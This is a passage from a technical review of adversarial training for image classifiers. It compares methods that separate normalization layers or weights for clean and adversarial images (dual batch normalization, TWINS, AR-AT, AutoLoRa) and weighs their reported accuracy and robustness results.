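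Those figures may not hold up, though if they did, they would be the best argument that batch statistics were the problem. Wang and colleagues ran a fast version of AutoAttack with only its two improved PGD attacks, and Rebuffi and colleagues write that NoFrost loses robustness against stronger attacks, though they give no number. It seems wise not to rely much on NoFrost, since a network with everything shared can hold up well under PGD-10 and then fail under AutoAttack.

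### Crossed layers and recalculated statistics

In a more direct test of the statistics, Zhang and colleagues had the layers standardize adversarial images with a mean and standard deviation computed from clean images. The clean images were used only to compute these statistics, and only the adversarial loss updated the weights. Robustness under PGD-10 during training was comparable to that of a network using the adversarial images' own statistics.

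They then trained on both losses with the statistics swapped, so that adversarial images used clean statistics and clean images used adversarial ones. At 16/255, the branch trained on adversarial images had 59.56% clean accuracy and 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and 22.51% for the network without the swap.

The mixed-distribution argument implies that crossing should do more harm than mixing. In the earlier worked example, mixed statistics left the adversarial values with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. Clean statistics would leave them with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, as if the layer had not standardized them. Crossing also leaves the clean values further from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 than mixing does. Yet of the two networks, only the crossed one is robust, so a poor fit between statistics and images is probably not what goes wrong in the mixed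 network.

A test on trained networks supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues took a network with dual batch normalization and replaced only the stored statistics in its robust mode. They computed the new statistics by passing images through the network until the running averages settled. These averages depend on both the images and the scales and offsets in earlier layers, so the researchers varied the images and the parameters separately. Every row below uses the adversarial scale and offset at test time.

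| Images behind the statistics | Scale and offset in use while computing them | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 51.33% | 46.19% | 22.51% |
| Clean | Adversarial | 51.75% | 46.55% | 24.40% |
| Clean | Clean | 17.1% | 9.16% | 9.80% |

The robust mode works just as well with statistics from clean images, provided that the images went through the adversarial scale and offset. Statistics copied from the clean mode make it fail. A constant guess would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the copied statistics have probably broken the classifier altogether rather than just made it vulnerable to attack. With the clean scale and offset, none of the three combinations gave meaningful robustness, and the highest figure was 0.45%, under PGD-10.

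### What the earlier plot compared

The same dependence on earlier layers undermines the plot of clean and adversarial statistics that Xie and Yuille offered as evidence. The two sets of statistics were computed on different kinds of images and with different scales and offsets, and either difference could have caused the gap.

Zhang and colleagues redrew the plot for 20 channels in an early layer of their own network, with all four combinations of images and parameters. Clean and adversarial images gave almost identical statistics when the scale and offset were the same, but the same images gave very different statistics when the scale and offset differed. They then compared the values in every layer using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must move to match another. With the adversarial scale and offset, the distance between the clean and adversarial statistics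 was almost zero in every layer, while the clean and adversarial scales and offsets were far apart. So the difference in Xie and Yuille's plot probably came mostly from using separate parameters for clean and adversarial images.

Wang and colleagues repeated the plot using statistics from two ResNet-26 networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones. Their version is even harder to interpret because the two networks differ in every weight.

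Zhang and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images, which had 94.0% accuracy. Random noise of up to 16/255 lowered its accuracy to 86.6%, and an adversarial perturbation of the same size lowered it to zero. Yet both shifted the layer statistics by about the same amount, so the size of the shift is evidently a poor predictor of how much a perturbation lowers accuracy.

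The normalization layer computes only the mean and standard deviation, so the argument about normalization depends on a difference in those statistics. Xie and Yuille cite several detectors that separate clean from adversarial images, which supports the idea that the images differ in some way. But two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still be easy to tell apart, so the detectors don't establish the difference that the argument needs.

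*DAT* (2024) finds the same contrast between a normalization layer's statistics and its learned scales and offsets. It trains ResNet-18 with one set of normalization layers for original images and another for recombined images, made by altering the originals' frequency content. Adversarial copies use the same set as the images they came from. Across the 20 normalization layers, the means and variances of the two sets stayed close, while the scales and offsets diverged, most of all in the early layers and the last one.

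Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) still use the older explanation in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They justify a second set of layers by the mixed distribution, and they find consistent gains from adding them. But they always duplicate the whole layer, so the gains could just as well come from the scale and offset.

### Two domains or two tasks

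Xie and Yuille's idea is that clean and adversarial images come from two distributions, which Zhang and colleagues call the two-domain hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a two-task hypothesis, under which the network needs some trainable parameters reserved for accuracy on clean images and others for robustness, even though the two kinds of images are fairly similar.

The two hypotheses lead to different predictions for a network that shares all of its normalization layers, including their statistics, and duplicates only the head. If mixed statistics are the problem, a second head should not help, because it comes after the layers where the statistics are mixed. If the problem is that the network is learning two tasks, a second head should help, since separate top layers are a common way to train one network on several tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained this network at 16/255.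 It had 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack with its adversarial head, and 91.43% and 1.30% with its clean head. The same network with one head had 0.48% under AutoAttack.

A second linear layer at the very end scores six points lower than dual batch normalization under AutoAttack, so the paper is generous in calling the two comparable. But if that layer undoes most of the collapse, mixed statistics alone cannot account for it.

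They then shared all the parameters instead, including those of the normalization layers and the head. They also added a KL term to the combined loss to penalize differences between the network's predictions for a clean image and for its adversarial copy.

| Network, 16/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of layers | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| One set of layers, with the KL term | 68.86% | 33.61% | 23.60% |
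| Two sets, robust mode | 61.84% | 31.67% | 22.51% |
| Two sets, clean mode | 94.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The KL term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60% in a network that had no separate parameters and computed its statistics from both clean and adversarial images. The network's clean accuracy was also seven points higher than that of the duplicated network's robust mode, so there is little reason to duplicate the layers for a single robust classifier at this budget. But the KL term cannot provide a second mode with 94% clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TRADES may work because of its own KL term.

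The two-task hypothesis fits these results much better than the two-domain one, but it is looser. It can explain why separate parameters help, since they let the network treat the two tasks differently, and also why the KL term helps, since it stops the network from doing so. It would be hard to find a helpful change that did not fit. The hypothesis does not easily explain why the network at 8/255 with separate statistics but no separate trainable parameters still reached 43% under AutoAttack. It suggests reserving some trainable parameters for each loss, but not which ones or how many.

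### How small the separate part can be

Rebuffi and colleagues addressed both questions with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. Its embedder, a single learned layer, turns each patch of the image into a token, here a list of 768 numbers. A positional embedding then adds learned numbers that mark where each patch was. The network also takes in a classification token, made up of 768 learned numbers that are the same for every input.

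They trained the network from scratch on ImageNet for 300 epochs with a perturbation budget of 4/255, duplicating one of these parts at a time. The training attack used two PGD steps and the test attack used 40.

| Duplicated part | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder | 591,000 | 83.51% | 77.68% | 50.69% |
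| Positional embedding | 151,000 | 83.65% | 77.75% | 49.99% |
| All scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.63% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.56% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

For comparison, standard training gave 82.64% clean accuracy and no robustness, while adversarial training alone gave 76.88% clean accuracy and 56.19% robust accuracy. Training on the combined loss with all parameters shared gave 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, even though the transformer uses layer normalization, which has no batch statistics to mix.

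The choice of which parameters to separate hardly matters. The embedder has 770 times as many parameters as the token, but separating it instead gains less than a point of robust accuracy. In clean mode, all four designs do slightly better than standard training but have practically no robustness. In robust mode, they all fall about six points short of adversarial training alone. Rebuffi and colleagues did not duplicate the attention layers or the other large blocks because they wanted to limit the extra parameters, so duplicating more of the network might close that gap.

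It is surprising that the classification token works at all. In many transformers the head reads this token's final state, but in this one it reads only the average of the other tokens. The classification token can therefore affect the output only through the attention layers, where the patch tokens take in information from it. Its 768 fixed numbers are still enough to reduce a classifier's robust accuracy from 50% to zero, and Rebuffi and colleagues do not explain why.

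The token, however, only selects between two kinds of behavior that the shared weights have to support. It does not store the robustness itself. This is consistent with the embedder's filters and with Xie and Yuille's attempt to make a standard network robust by retraining only its normalization layers, which ended at 0%. After training with weights of 0.4 or 0.6 on the clean loss, the embedder's filters contained circle and star patterns that appear after neither standard nor adversarial training, rather than looking like a blend of the two.

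Separate parameters also don't make up for a weak training attack. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the two PGD steps with either of two one-step methods, robust accuracy in robust mode was 0.00% and clean accuracy fell to about 81%, below that of standard training. They suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. The adversarial images then stop being hard, so they no longer help the clean mode either. Using five PGD steps instead of two added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy. One-step attacks gave much better results in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, so this failure may be specific to training from scratch.

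#### The weight on the clean loss

The results in the table give equal weight to the two losses. Rebuffi and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the weight on the clean loss, in steps of 0.1. Between 0 and 0.4 they found the expected trade-off, with a larger $\alpha$ favoring the clean mode and a smaller one the robust mode. Above 0.4, lowering $\alpha$ improved both the clean mode's clean accuracy and the robust mode's robust accuracy. At 0.4 these were 83.76% and 52.19%, compared with 83.56% and 49.87% at 0.5. The robust mode kept 49.55% accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack, compared with 54.15% for adversarial training alone, so its robustness is not an artifact of PGD.

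Over more than half of the range, the clean mode improves as the clean loss is given less weight. Training the shared weights on adversarial images must therefore help with clean images too, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the two tasks compete for those weights. The usual equal weighting, which Zhang and colleagues kept throughout, may also understate how well designs with separate parameters can perform.

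The gain in clean accuracy also appears on datasets other than ImageNet. A smaller transformer with two classification tokens was trained from scratch on seven of them, and its clean mode beat standard training on all seven at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07% at 2/255. At 8/255, the clean mode was worse than standard training on two of the seven, street-view house numbers and a set of simulated 3D scenes. These results are for clean accuracy only.

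#### Moving the token to a new task

Rebuffi and colleagues also fine-tuned the ImageNet model on five new datasets. They used only clean images, so this was not robust fine-tuning, but the results give some idea of what the token does in a pretrained network. When they trained only a new head, average accuracy was 79.27% starting in clean mode and 72.65% starting in robust mode. Training the token's 768 parameters along with the head raised the averages to 80.61% and 80.17%, which removed almost all of the difference between the two starting points.

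Fine-tuning all the weights gave 88.40% when starting from robust mode and 88.28% from clean mode, so the choice of starting token made almost no difference. Both results were about a point higher than those from a network pretrained on clean images alone (87.35%) or adversarial images alone (87.29%).

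## Second normalization branches used only during training

If a network has a clean mode and a robust mode, its user must choose which to run. TWINS and AR-AT avoid that choice by training with two sets of batch normalization layers and keeping only one, so the result is an ordinary classifier. AdvProp does the same, but it keeps the clean layers to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas TWINS and AR-AT aim for robustness.

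TWINS fine-tunes a network that is already robust and uses the extra normalization statistics to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. AR-AT trains from scratch and uses the extra normalization layers for clean images.

### TWINS: one set of weights under old and new statistics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, studied how to keep an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 robust while it learns a new task. They first examined two common approaches, one model-based and one data-based, and found that neither improved both clean accuracy and robustness. They then focused on the batch statistics from pretraining, which ordinary fine-tuning soon replaces with those of the new images.

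TWINS (two-wing normalization) adds a second network, the frozen network, which standardizes every channel with the fixed pretraining mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The adaptive network uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the current batch, as a normal batch normalization layer does. The two networks share everything else, including the scales and offsets, so the frozen network adds no trainable parameters.

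At each training step, PGD perturbs the images by attacking the adaptive network. The training program splits the perturbed batch into two parts, $x'_1$ and $x'_2$, with labels $y_1$ and $y_2$. The first part passes through the frozen network and the second through the adaptive one. With $\theta$ for the shared parameters, the loss is

$$L\big(f(x'_1;\,\theta,\mu_0,\sigma_0),\,y_1\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L\big(f(x'_2;\,\theta,\mu,\sigma),\,y_2\big),$$

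where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adaptive network. Both terms update $\theta$. Since each image passes through only one of the networks, the second network adds little to the cost of a step.

Both parts of the batch are adversarial, and this loss uses no clean images. TWINS therefore separates two sets of statistics, but not a clean objective from an adversarial one. Later work can obscure this. For example, Xu and colleagues describe TWINS as adding a "dual batch normalization" module and cite AdvProp for it, although AdvProp, unlike TWINS, divides its images into clean and adversarial ones.

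A second version of TWINS uses the TRADES loss, which does include clean images. As Xu and colleagues write it, the whole loss, cross-entropy on clean images plus the KL term, applies to each network, one using the frozen statistics and the other the current ones. Both networks process clean and adversarial images, so this version doesn't assign one network to each objective either. Nothing in this loss keeps the two kinds of image separate when the adaptive network computes its statistics, and Xie and Yuille warned about this mixing.

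The frozen network may help by keeping the shared weights close to values that suit the pretraining statistics. Suppose fine-tuning triples the values in some channel. The adaptive network divides by the new standard deviation, which cancels the change. The frozen network still divides by $\sigma_0$, so the larger values pass into the next layer, where they will probably raise the loss. Training therefore discourages such changes to the weights, and this may preserve some of the pretrained network's robustness. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the statistics of a robust network, they found that a mismatch between weights and statistics can do serious damage.

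Liu and colleagues tested TWINS on five image classification datasets and report improvements in both clean accuracy and robustness. They also report a reduction in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the network continues to improve on its training images. Xu and colleagues, however, describe the gain in robustness over ordinary TRADES fine-tuning as slight and point out that the TWINS results depended on a grid search for good settings on each dataset. TWINS might do worse without this tuning, and a comparison is fair only if the other methods had a similar search.

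### The effective learning rate

Liu and colleagues give a second explanation for the gains, based on the size of the training steps. In a normal batch normalization layer, the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, but with the frozen network this relationship no longer holds.

Let $w$ be the weights that produce one channel. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies every value in the channel by $c$, along with their mean and standard deviation. Standardizing cancels the factor, so the layer's output and the loss stay the same (ignoring the tiny constant that the layer adds to avoid dividing by zero):

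$$L(cw)=L(w).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ and dividing by $c$ gives

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w).$$

Only the direction of $w$ affects the output, so doubling the length of $w$ halves the gradient. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ by roughly $\eta\,\|\nabla L(w)\|/\|w\|$, so with twice the length, the same learning rate turns the weights only a quarter as far. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|w\|^2$.

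In the frozen network, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are constants. If $a$ is the layer's input, so that the channel's value is $w\cdot a$, the output is

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot a-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}+b,$$

and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $\gamma a/\sigma_0$. The length of $w$ no longer appears. If the gradient that reaches the layer from above stays the same, doubling the weights leaves their gradient unchanged, and the relative size of a step falls to a half instead of a quarter.

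TWINS adds the gradients of the two networks, so its steps shrink more slowly as the weights grow. Liu and colleagues argue that this raises the effective learning rate without making training unstable. The higher rate helps the network move away sooner from a starting point that is suboptimal for the new task, and they also credit it with the reduction in robust overfitting.

A higher $\eta$ would not have quite the same effect. With batch statistics, the gradient is at right angles to $w$, because moving along $w$ changes only its length and leaves the loss alone. By Pythagoras's theorem, every plain gradient step then makes $w$ longer:

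$$\|w-\eta\nabla L\|^2=\|w\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

A higher learning rate makes the weight norm grow faster, which partly cancels the increase in the rate. Weight decay complicates this because it shrinks the weights at every step, but the frozen network has an effect that changing $\eta$ alone does not.

However, the derivation works for any fixed $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, not just those from a robust network. If the learning rate were the whole explanation, uninformative constants of a reasonable size should work about as well. They should work worse if the robust network's statistics carry over robustness.

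### AR-AT: pulling adversarial representations towards clean ones

Much like Xie and Yuille, Waseda and colleagues pass clean images through one set of normalization layers and adversarial images through the other. Their method, AR-AT (asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training), also adds a term that makes the network process an image and its adversarial copy similarly.

This term applies to a representation, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for an image. Let $z$ be the representation of a clean image $x$, $z'$ that of its adversarial copy $x'$, and $D$ a measure of the distance between them. The simplest version of the method adds $D(z',z)$ to the two classification losses. This can make the representations similar without making them useful. In one network trained this way, the clean and adversarial representations had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest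 of the methods compared, but the network was less accurate than one trained with AR-AT and separated the classes less clearly.

The distance can fall because $z'$ moves towards $z$ or because $z$ moves towards $z'$. Waseda and colleagues want only the first, since the second moves a good representation towards a damaged one. They separate the two with a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which treats a value as a constant when computing gradients:

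$$\nabla D(z',z)=\nabla D(z',\mathrm{sg}(z))+\nabla D(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z).$$

AR-AT keeps the first term and drops the second. The paper reports that this also reduces the conflict between the distance term and the classification losses.

The paper illustrates the idea with a single linear layer, where $z=W^\top x$ and $z'=z+W^\top\delta$ for a perturbation $\delta$. It argues that the first term shrinks $r=W^\top\delta$, the layer's response to the perturbation. But the gradients in this example don't quite support that. If $D$ is half the squared distance, the gradients of the two terms with respect to $W$ are

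$$(x+\delta)\,r^\top \quad\text{and}\quad -x\,r^\top,$$

which add up to $\delta\,r^\top$. The full distance therefore acts only on the response to $\delta$. The first term alone mostly changes the response to $x$, which is much larger than $\delta$, so it moves both representations in the same direction and hardly narrows the gap.

A deep network with a different distance measure may not behave this way. But Waseda and colleagues found that clean and adversarial representations moved further apart during training when they added the stop-gradient, and they agree that it weakens the pull between the two. If the stop-gradient helps, it probably doesn't do so by making the representations more alike.

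The complete loss is

$$\lambda_a L(f_a(x'),y)+\lambda_c L(f_c(x),y)+\rho\,D\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big).$$

Here $f_a$ is the network with the adversarial normalization layers, which produces $z'$, and $f_c$ is the same network with the clean normalization layers, which produces $z$. The predictor $h$ is a small network of two linear layers trained to predict the clean representation from the adversarial one. Waseda and colleagues added it because the perturbations change throughout training, and the predictor can account for some of that variation, which reduces its effect on the classifier's weights.

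The weight $\lambda_a$ is the clean network's training accuracy in the previous epoch, and $\lambda_c$ is $1-\lambda_a$. If that accuracy is 90%, the adversarial loss gets a weight of 0.9 and the clean loss 0.1. Because of the stop-gradient, the clean normalization layers learn only from the clean loss, but the shared convolutions learn from all three terms.

### Accuracy of AR-AT

Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-34-10 from scratch for 100 epochs, using PGD-10 attacks with a budget of 8/255. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. MART is a variant of TRADES that emphasizes misclassified images. LBGAT trains a separate teacher network on clean images and trains the robust network to match its outputs. The last row shows AR-AT with its weights averaged over training.

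| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% / 42.42% | 55.82% / 19.50% | 86.06% / 46.26% | 59.83% / 23.94% |
| TRADES | 81.25% / 48.54% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| MART | 82.15% / 47.83% | 54.54% / 26.04% | 86.10% / 49.11% | 57.75% / 24.89% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% / 48.85% | 65.87% / 23.19% | 88.19% / 52.56% | 68.17% / 26.92% |
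| AR-AT | 87.82% / 49.02% | 67.51% / 23.38% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 72.51% / 24.18% |
| AR-AT, averaged weights | 86.44% / 50.28% | 67.17% / 24.36% | 90.06% / 54.03% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

AR-AT has the highest clean accuracy in every column, but its robustness is less remarkable. Without weight averaging, it leads under AutoAttack only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it beats LBGAT by 0.17 points, less than the variation between runs. With averaging, it leads in three columns, but none of the other methods in the table used averaging. Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which favors AR-AT because most of its improvement is in clean accuracy.

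Their wider comparison on CIFAR-10 includes methods that are more robust but less accurate on clean images. The most robust combines TRADES with two other techniques and reached 57.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.10% on clean images. ARREST fine-tunes a network while keeping its representations close to those of a fixed standard model. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, ARREST's reported accuracy was 73.05% on clean images and 24.32% under AutoAttack. Both figures are slightly higher than those for AR-AT without averaging.

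The results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, follow a similar pattern. AR-AT had 88.66% clean accuracy and 59.28% under AutoAttack, while MART had 84.07% and 59.89%. A training step with AR-AT took 15% longer than in ordinary adversarial training, compared with about 50% longer for TRADES and LBGAT.

### What the split layers add

AR-AT has several parts, so its main results do not isolate the effect of the second set of layers. Waseda and colleagues tested the split layers and the stop-gradient separately, in a simpler version with fixed loss weights and no predictor. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

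| Network and dataset | Neither | Stop-gradient only | Split layers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.93% / 46.50% | 82.47% / 45.21% | 84.35% / 47.96% | 85.51% / 49.30% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.25% / 41.17% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 88.27% / 47.98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 67.04% / 22.25% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.70% / 20.72% | 61.82% / 19.76% | 62.72% / 24.32% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

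Splitting the layers raised both accuracies in all eight comparisons, with or without the stop-gradient. The gains under AutoAttack ranged from 1.5 to 6.1 points. This is good evidence that splitting the layers helps, though the paper does not report how much these results vary between runs.

The stop-gradient had mixed effects on its own. Once the layers were split, it raised clean accuracy by one to five points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most a little over one point. Adding the predictor as well raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by either 0.8 or 1.7 points (two tables in the paper disagree) and left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged.

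Even without either addition, the ResNet-18 kept 46.50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same architecture with one set of normalization layers reached only 7.03% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the combined loss at the same budget. The distance term probably prevented the collapse here, as their KL term did at 16/255, so the split layers are improving a network that already works.

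The advantage is less clear with a different loss. Waseda and colleagues made an asymmetric version of TRADES, which compares the network's outputs instead of its representations and adds a classification loss on adversarial images. With split normalization layers and a stop-gradient, it reached 85.62% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack. Removing only the split lowered clean accuracy by almost five points, to 80.90%, but slightly raised accuracy under AutoAttack, to 49.93%.

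The AR-AT paper explains the benefit with the mixed-distribution argument and offers new evidence for it. The running means varied a lot throughout training when clean and adversarial inputs shared one set of normalization layers, but were consistently more stable in the clean layers of a split network. However, AR-AT discards the clean layers after training. The means in the adversarial layers it keeps were only as stable as those in the shared layers, or somewhat more stable, so the evidence only weakly supports the idea that stability improves the final classifier.

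Another experiment varied how much of the network the clean and adversarial images shared, from nothing to all the convolutions. Without split normalization layers, robustness was poor when the images shared weights and better when they had separate networks. With split layers, sharing weights improved the results. A full second network, like LBGAT's teacher, therefore seems unnecessary if the normalization layers are separate, at least for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10-sized problems.

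### What each method discards

After training, TWINS discards the pretraining statistics, two stored numbers per channel. Both of its networks learn to classify adversarial images, so it has no network specialized for clean images to switch to and uses the adaptive network for every input.

After training, AR-AT discards the predictor and the full set of clean normalization layers. When Waseda and colleagues ran a trained ResNet-18 with the clean layers instead of the adversarial ones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.93% to 92.84% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. AR-AT thus trains the usual two-mode network but keeps only the adversarial mode, losing about five points of accuracy on images known to be clean.

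The remaining mode is good enough for all images because its clean accuracy is unusually high. In Zhang and colleagues' network with two full sets of layers, the robust mode had 82.77% clean accuracy at the same budget, about five points below AR-AT. The two papers differ in their training details, but the stop-gradient results suggest that part of the gap comes from imitating the clean branch.

*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) also trains with separate layers for clean and adversarial images, but unlike AR-AT, it keeps the clean layers after training and uses them for both kinds of image. AR-AT's clean layers would not work for this, since their accuracy under attack is only 1.98%. The 2024 method adds loss terms that align the predictions, feature statistics and gradients of the two branches, and any robustness in its clean layers has to come from those terms and the shared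 weights.

Waseda and colleagues leave open whether AR-AT can work in transformers, which usually have layer normalization. Adding a second scale and offset might be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found that doing so restored some robustness in a vision transformer. TWINS would be harder to adapt, because layer normalization has no pretraining statistics to freeze.

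## AutoLoRa: a low-rank branch for the clean loss

Like TWINS, AutoLoRa fine-tunes an adversarially pretrained network and produces an ordinary classifier, but it separates weights rather than the normalization layers that TWINS separates. Xu and colleagues designed it after finding that the clean and adversarial gradients pointed in partly opposite directions during TRADES fine-tuning. They therefore use the clean loss to train a low-rank branch instead of the feature extractor.

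### The loss

Let $W$ be the weights of the feature extractor and $v$ those of the head. Adversarial images pass through the ordinary network, and clean images pass through a copy with the low-rank update $BA$ added to $W$:

$$f_a(x')=f(x';\,W,\,v),\qquad f_c(x)=f(x;\,\mathrm{sg}(W)+BA,\,v).$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is the same stop-gradient as in AR-AT. The loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_c(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_a(x'),y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_a(x'),f_c(x)\big).$$

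The first two terms are the clean and adversarial classification losses. The KL term penalizes the network when its prediction for the adversarial image differs from the branch's prediction for the clean one. TRADES has a similar term, but it compares the network's adversarial prediction with the same network's clean prediction. In AutoLoRa, the clean prediction comes from a version of the network that the clean loss has adjusted. Xu and colleagues describe the branch as a teacher and the feature extractor as its student, because the extractor learns from the branch only through the KL term.

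This notation represents the whole feature extractor as one matrix. A ResNet has many convolutional layers, so the branch presumably has a pair of thin matrices for each one, though the paper does not specify this.

A training step goes as follows.

1. At the start of each epoch, the training program measures the branch's accuracy on the clean training images and uses it to set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.
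2. For each batch, PGD-10 perturbs the images within a budget of 8/255 to raise the cross-entropy loss of $f_a$. The branch plays no part in the attack.
3. The clean images pass through $W+BA$ and the head, and the adversarial images pass through $W$ and the same head.
4. The program adds the three terms, and the optimizer updates $W$, $v$, $A$ and $B$ together.

$B$ starts at zero, so the branch is at first identical to the network. It never becomes fully independent, because its weights are always $W+BA$ and every adversarial update to $W$ changes them too. If such an update hurts accuracy on clean images, the teacher gets worse along with the student unless $BA$ can compensate. LBGAT avoids this by using a separate network as its teacher, which requires far more computing resources.

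### Where the gradients go

The formula determines which parameters each term can update.

| Loss term | Feature extractor $W$ | Branch $A$, $B$ | Head $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | Yes | No | Yes |
| KL | Yes, through the adversarial prediction | Yes, through the clean prediction | Yes, through both |

The main idea, shown in the first row, is that the clean classification loss cannot update $W$, so it cannot conflict with the adversarial loss there. The separation is less complete in the rest of the network.

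The head still receives both losses. It has only about 51,000 of ResNet-18's 11 million parameters when there are 100 classes, but adding a second head alone undid much of the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' network. AutoLoRa might benefit from a second head too.

The KL term also trains the branch. In ordinary distillation the teacher stays fixed while the student learns to match it. Here, the formula stops the gradient only at $W$, and the published algorithm updates $A$ and $B$ with the gradient of the whole loss, so the teacher also moves towards the student's predictions on adversarial images. This could be a strong effect. Once the branch classifies 90% of the training images correctly, the clean loss has a weight of 0.1 and the KL term a weight of 5.4. (The weights alone do not determine the size of the gradients, but the difference is large.)

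One more stop-gradient would prevent this and better fit the description of the branch as a teacher, but the paper's formula and algorithm do not include one. A similar stop-gradient improved clean accuracy in AR-AT. If AutoLoRa is trained as printed, adding one might improve its clean accuracy, which is often slightly below that of TWINS.

The paper also doesn't say how it handles normalization layers. A low-rank product can modify a convolution, but it has no obvious counterpart for a normalization layer's scale or offset, so the clean and adversarial passes probably share those. It is less clear whether they share batch statistics. If each pass computes its own, the method separates the two objectives more than its formula shows, and separate statistics alone made a big difference in Zhang and colleagues' networks at 8/255. Separate statistics can't fully explain AutoLoRa's gains, though,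 because it also slightly improved vision transformers, which have no batch statistics.

### Cost and inference

Unlike ordinary LoRA, AutoLoRa trains all of $W$ as well as the branch, which at the default rank of 8 adds 4.87% to the extractor's parameter count. The optimizer therefore stores slightly more than in full fine-tuning, so AutoLoRa is not parameter-efficient despite its name.

The title of the 2023 preprint added to the confusion by calling the method "parameter-free". Xu and colleagues meant that users have no settings to tune, and they dropped the term from the title of the 2024 version, published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The preprint fixes the maximum value of $\lambda_2$ at 6, while the later version lets users change this maximum from its default of 6.

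Xu and colleagues call the method low-cost but report no training times. Low-rank modules can slow training even when they save memory. In their sparse fine-tuning experiments, Wang and colleagues measured 1.63 seconds per training step for LoRA on a vision transformer and 1.12 seconds for full adversarial training. AutoLoRa's overhead should be smaller because its PGD steps do not use the branch and TRADES fine-tuning already needs a pass over the clean images.

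The user discards the branch after training, so the final model has no clean mode. Keeping the branch would add one and increase the parameter count by about 5%, but the paper doesn't report the branch's accuracy on test images, so it is hard to say whether this would be worthwhile.

### A schedule that works like a warm-up

Xu and colleagues set the loss weights from $p$, the branch's accuracy on clean training images:

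$$\lambda_1=1-p^\alpha,\qquad \lambda_2=6\,p^\alpha.$$

The default is $\alpha=1$. If the branch classifies 40% of the images correctly, $\lambda_1$ is 0.6 and $\lambda_2$ is 2.4. At 90%, they are 0.1 and 5.4. Training therefore starts with most of the weight on the clean loss and moves towards the adversarial terms as the branch improves. (AR-AT uses the same rule to balance its two classification losses.)

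The two versions of the paper justify these formulas differently. The preprint argues that the branch, which acts as a teacher, should first learn the clean images well, and that the network should rely more on the branch's predictions as they improve. The ICLR version bases its justification on graduated optimization, which solves an easy version of a problem before the hard one. Both are reasonable, but there may be a simpler explanation.

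Writing $s$ for $p^\alpha$ and substituting the formulas into the loss gives

$$(1-s)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_c(x),y)+s\,\Big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_a(x'),y)+6\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_a(x'),f_c(x)\big)\Big].$$

The balance between the two adversarial terms never changes. The clean loss does not reach the feature extractor, so the extractor's gradient is always $s$ times the gradient of the expression in brackets. Apart from weight decay, multiplying the gradient by $s$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $s$, so the schedule is a learning-rate warm-up for the extractor.

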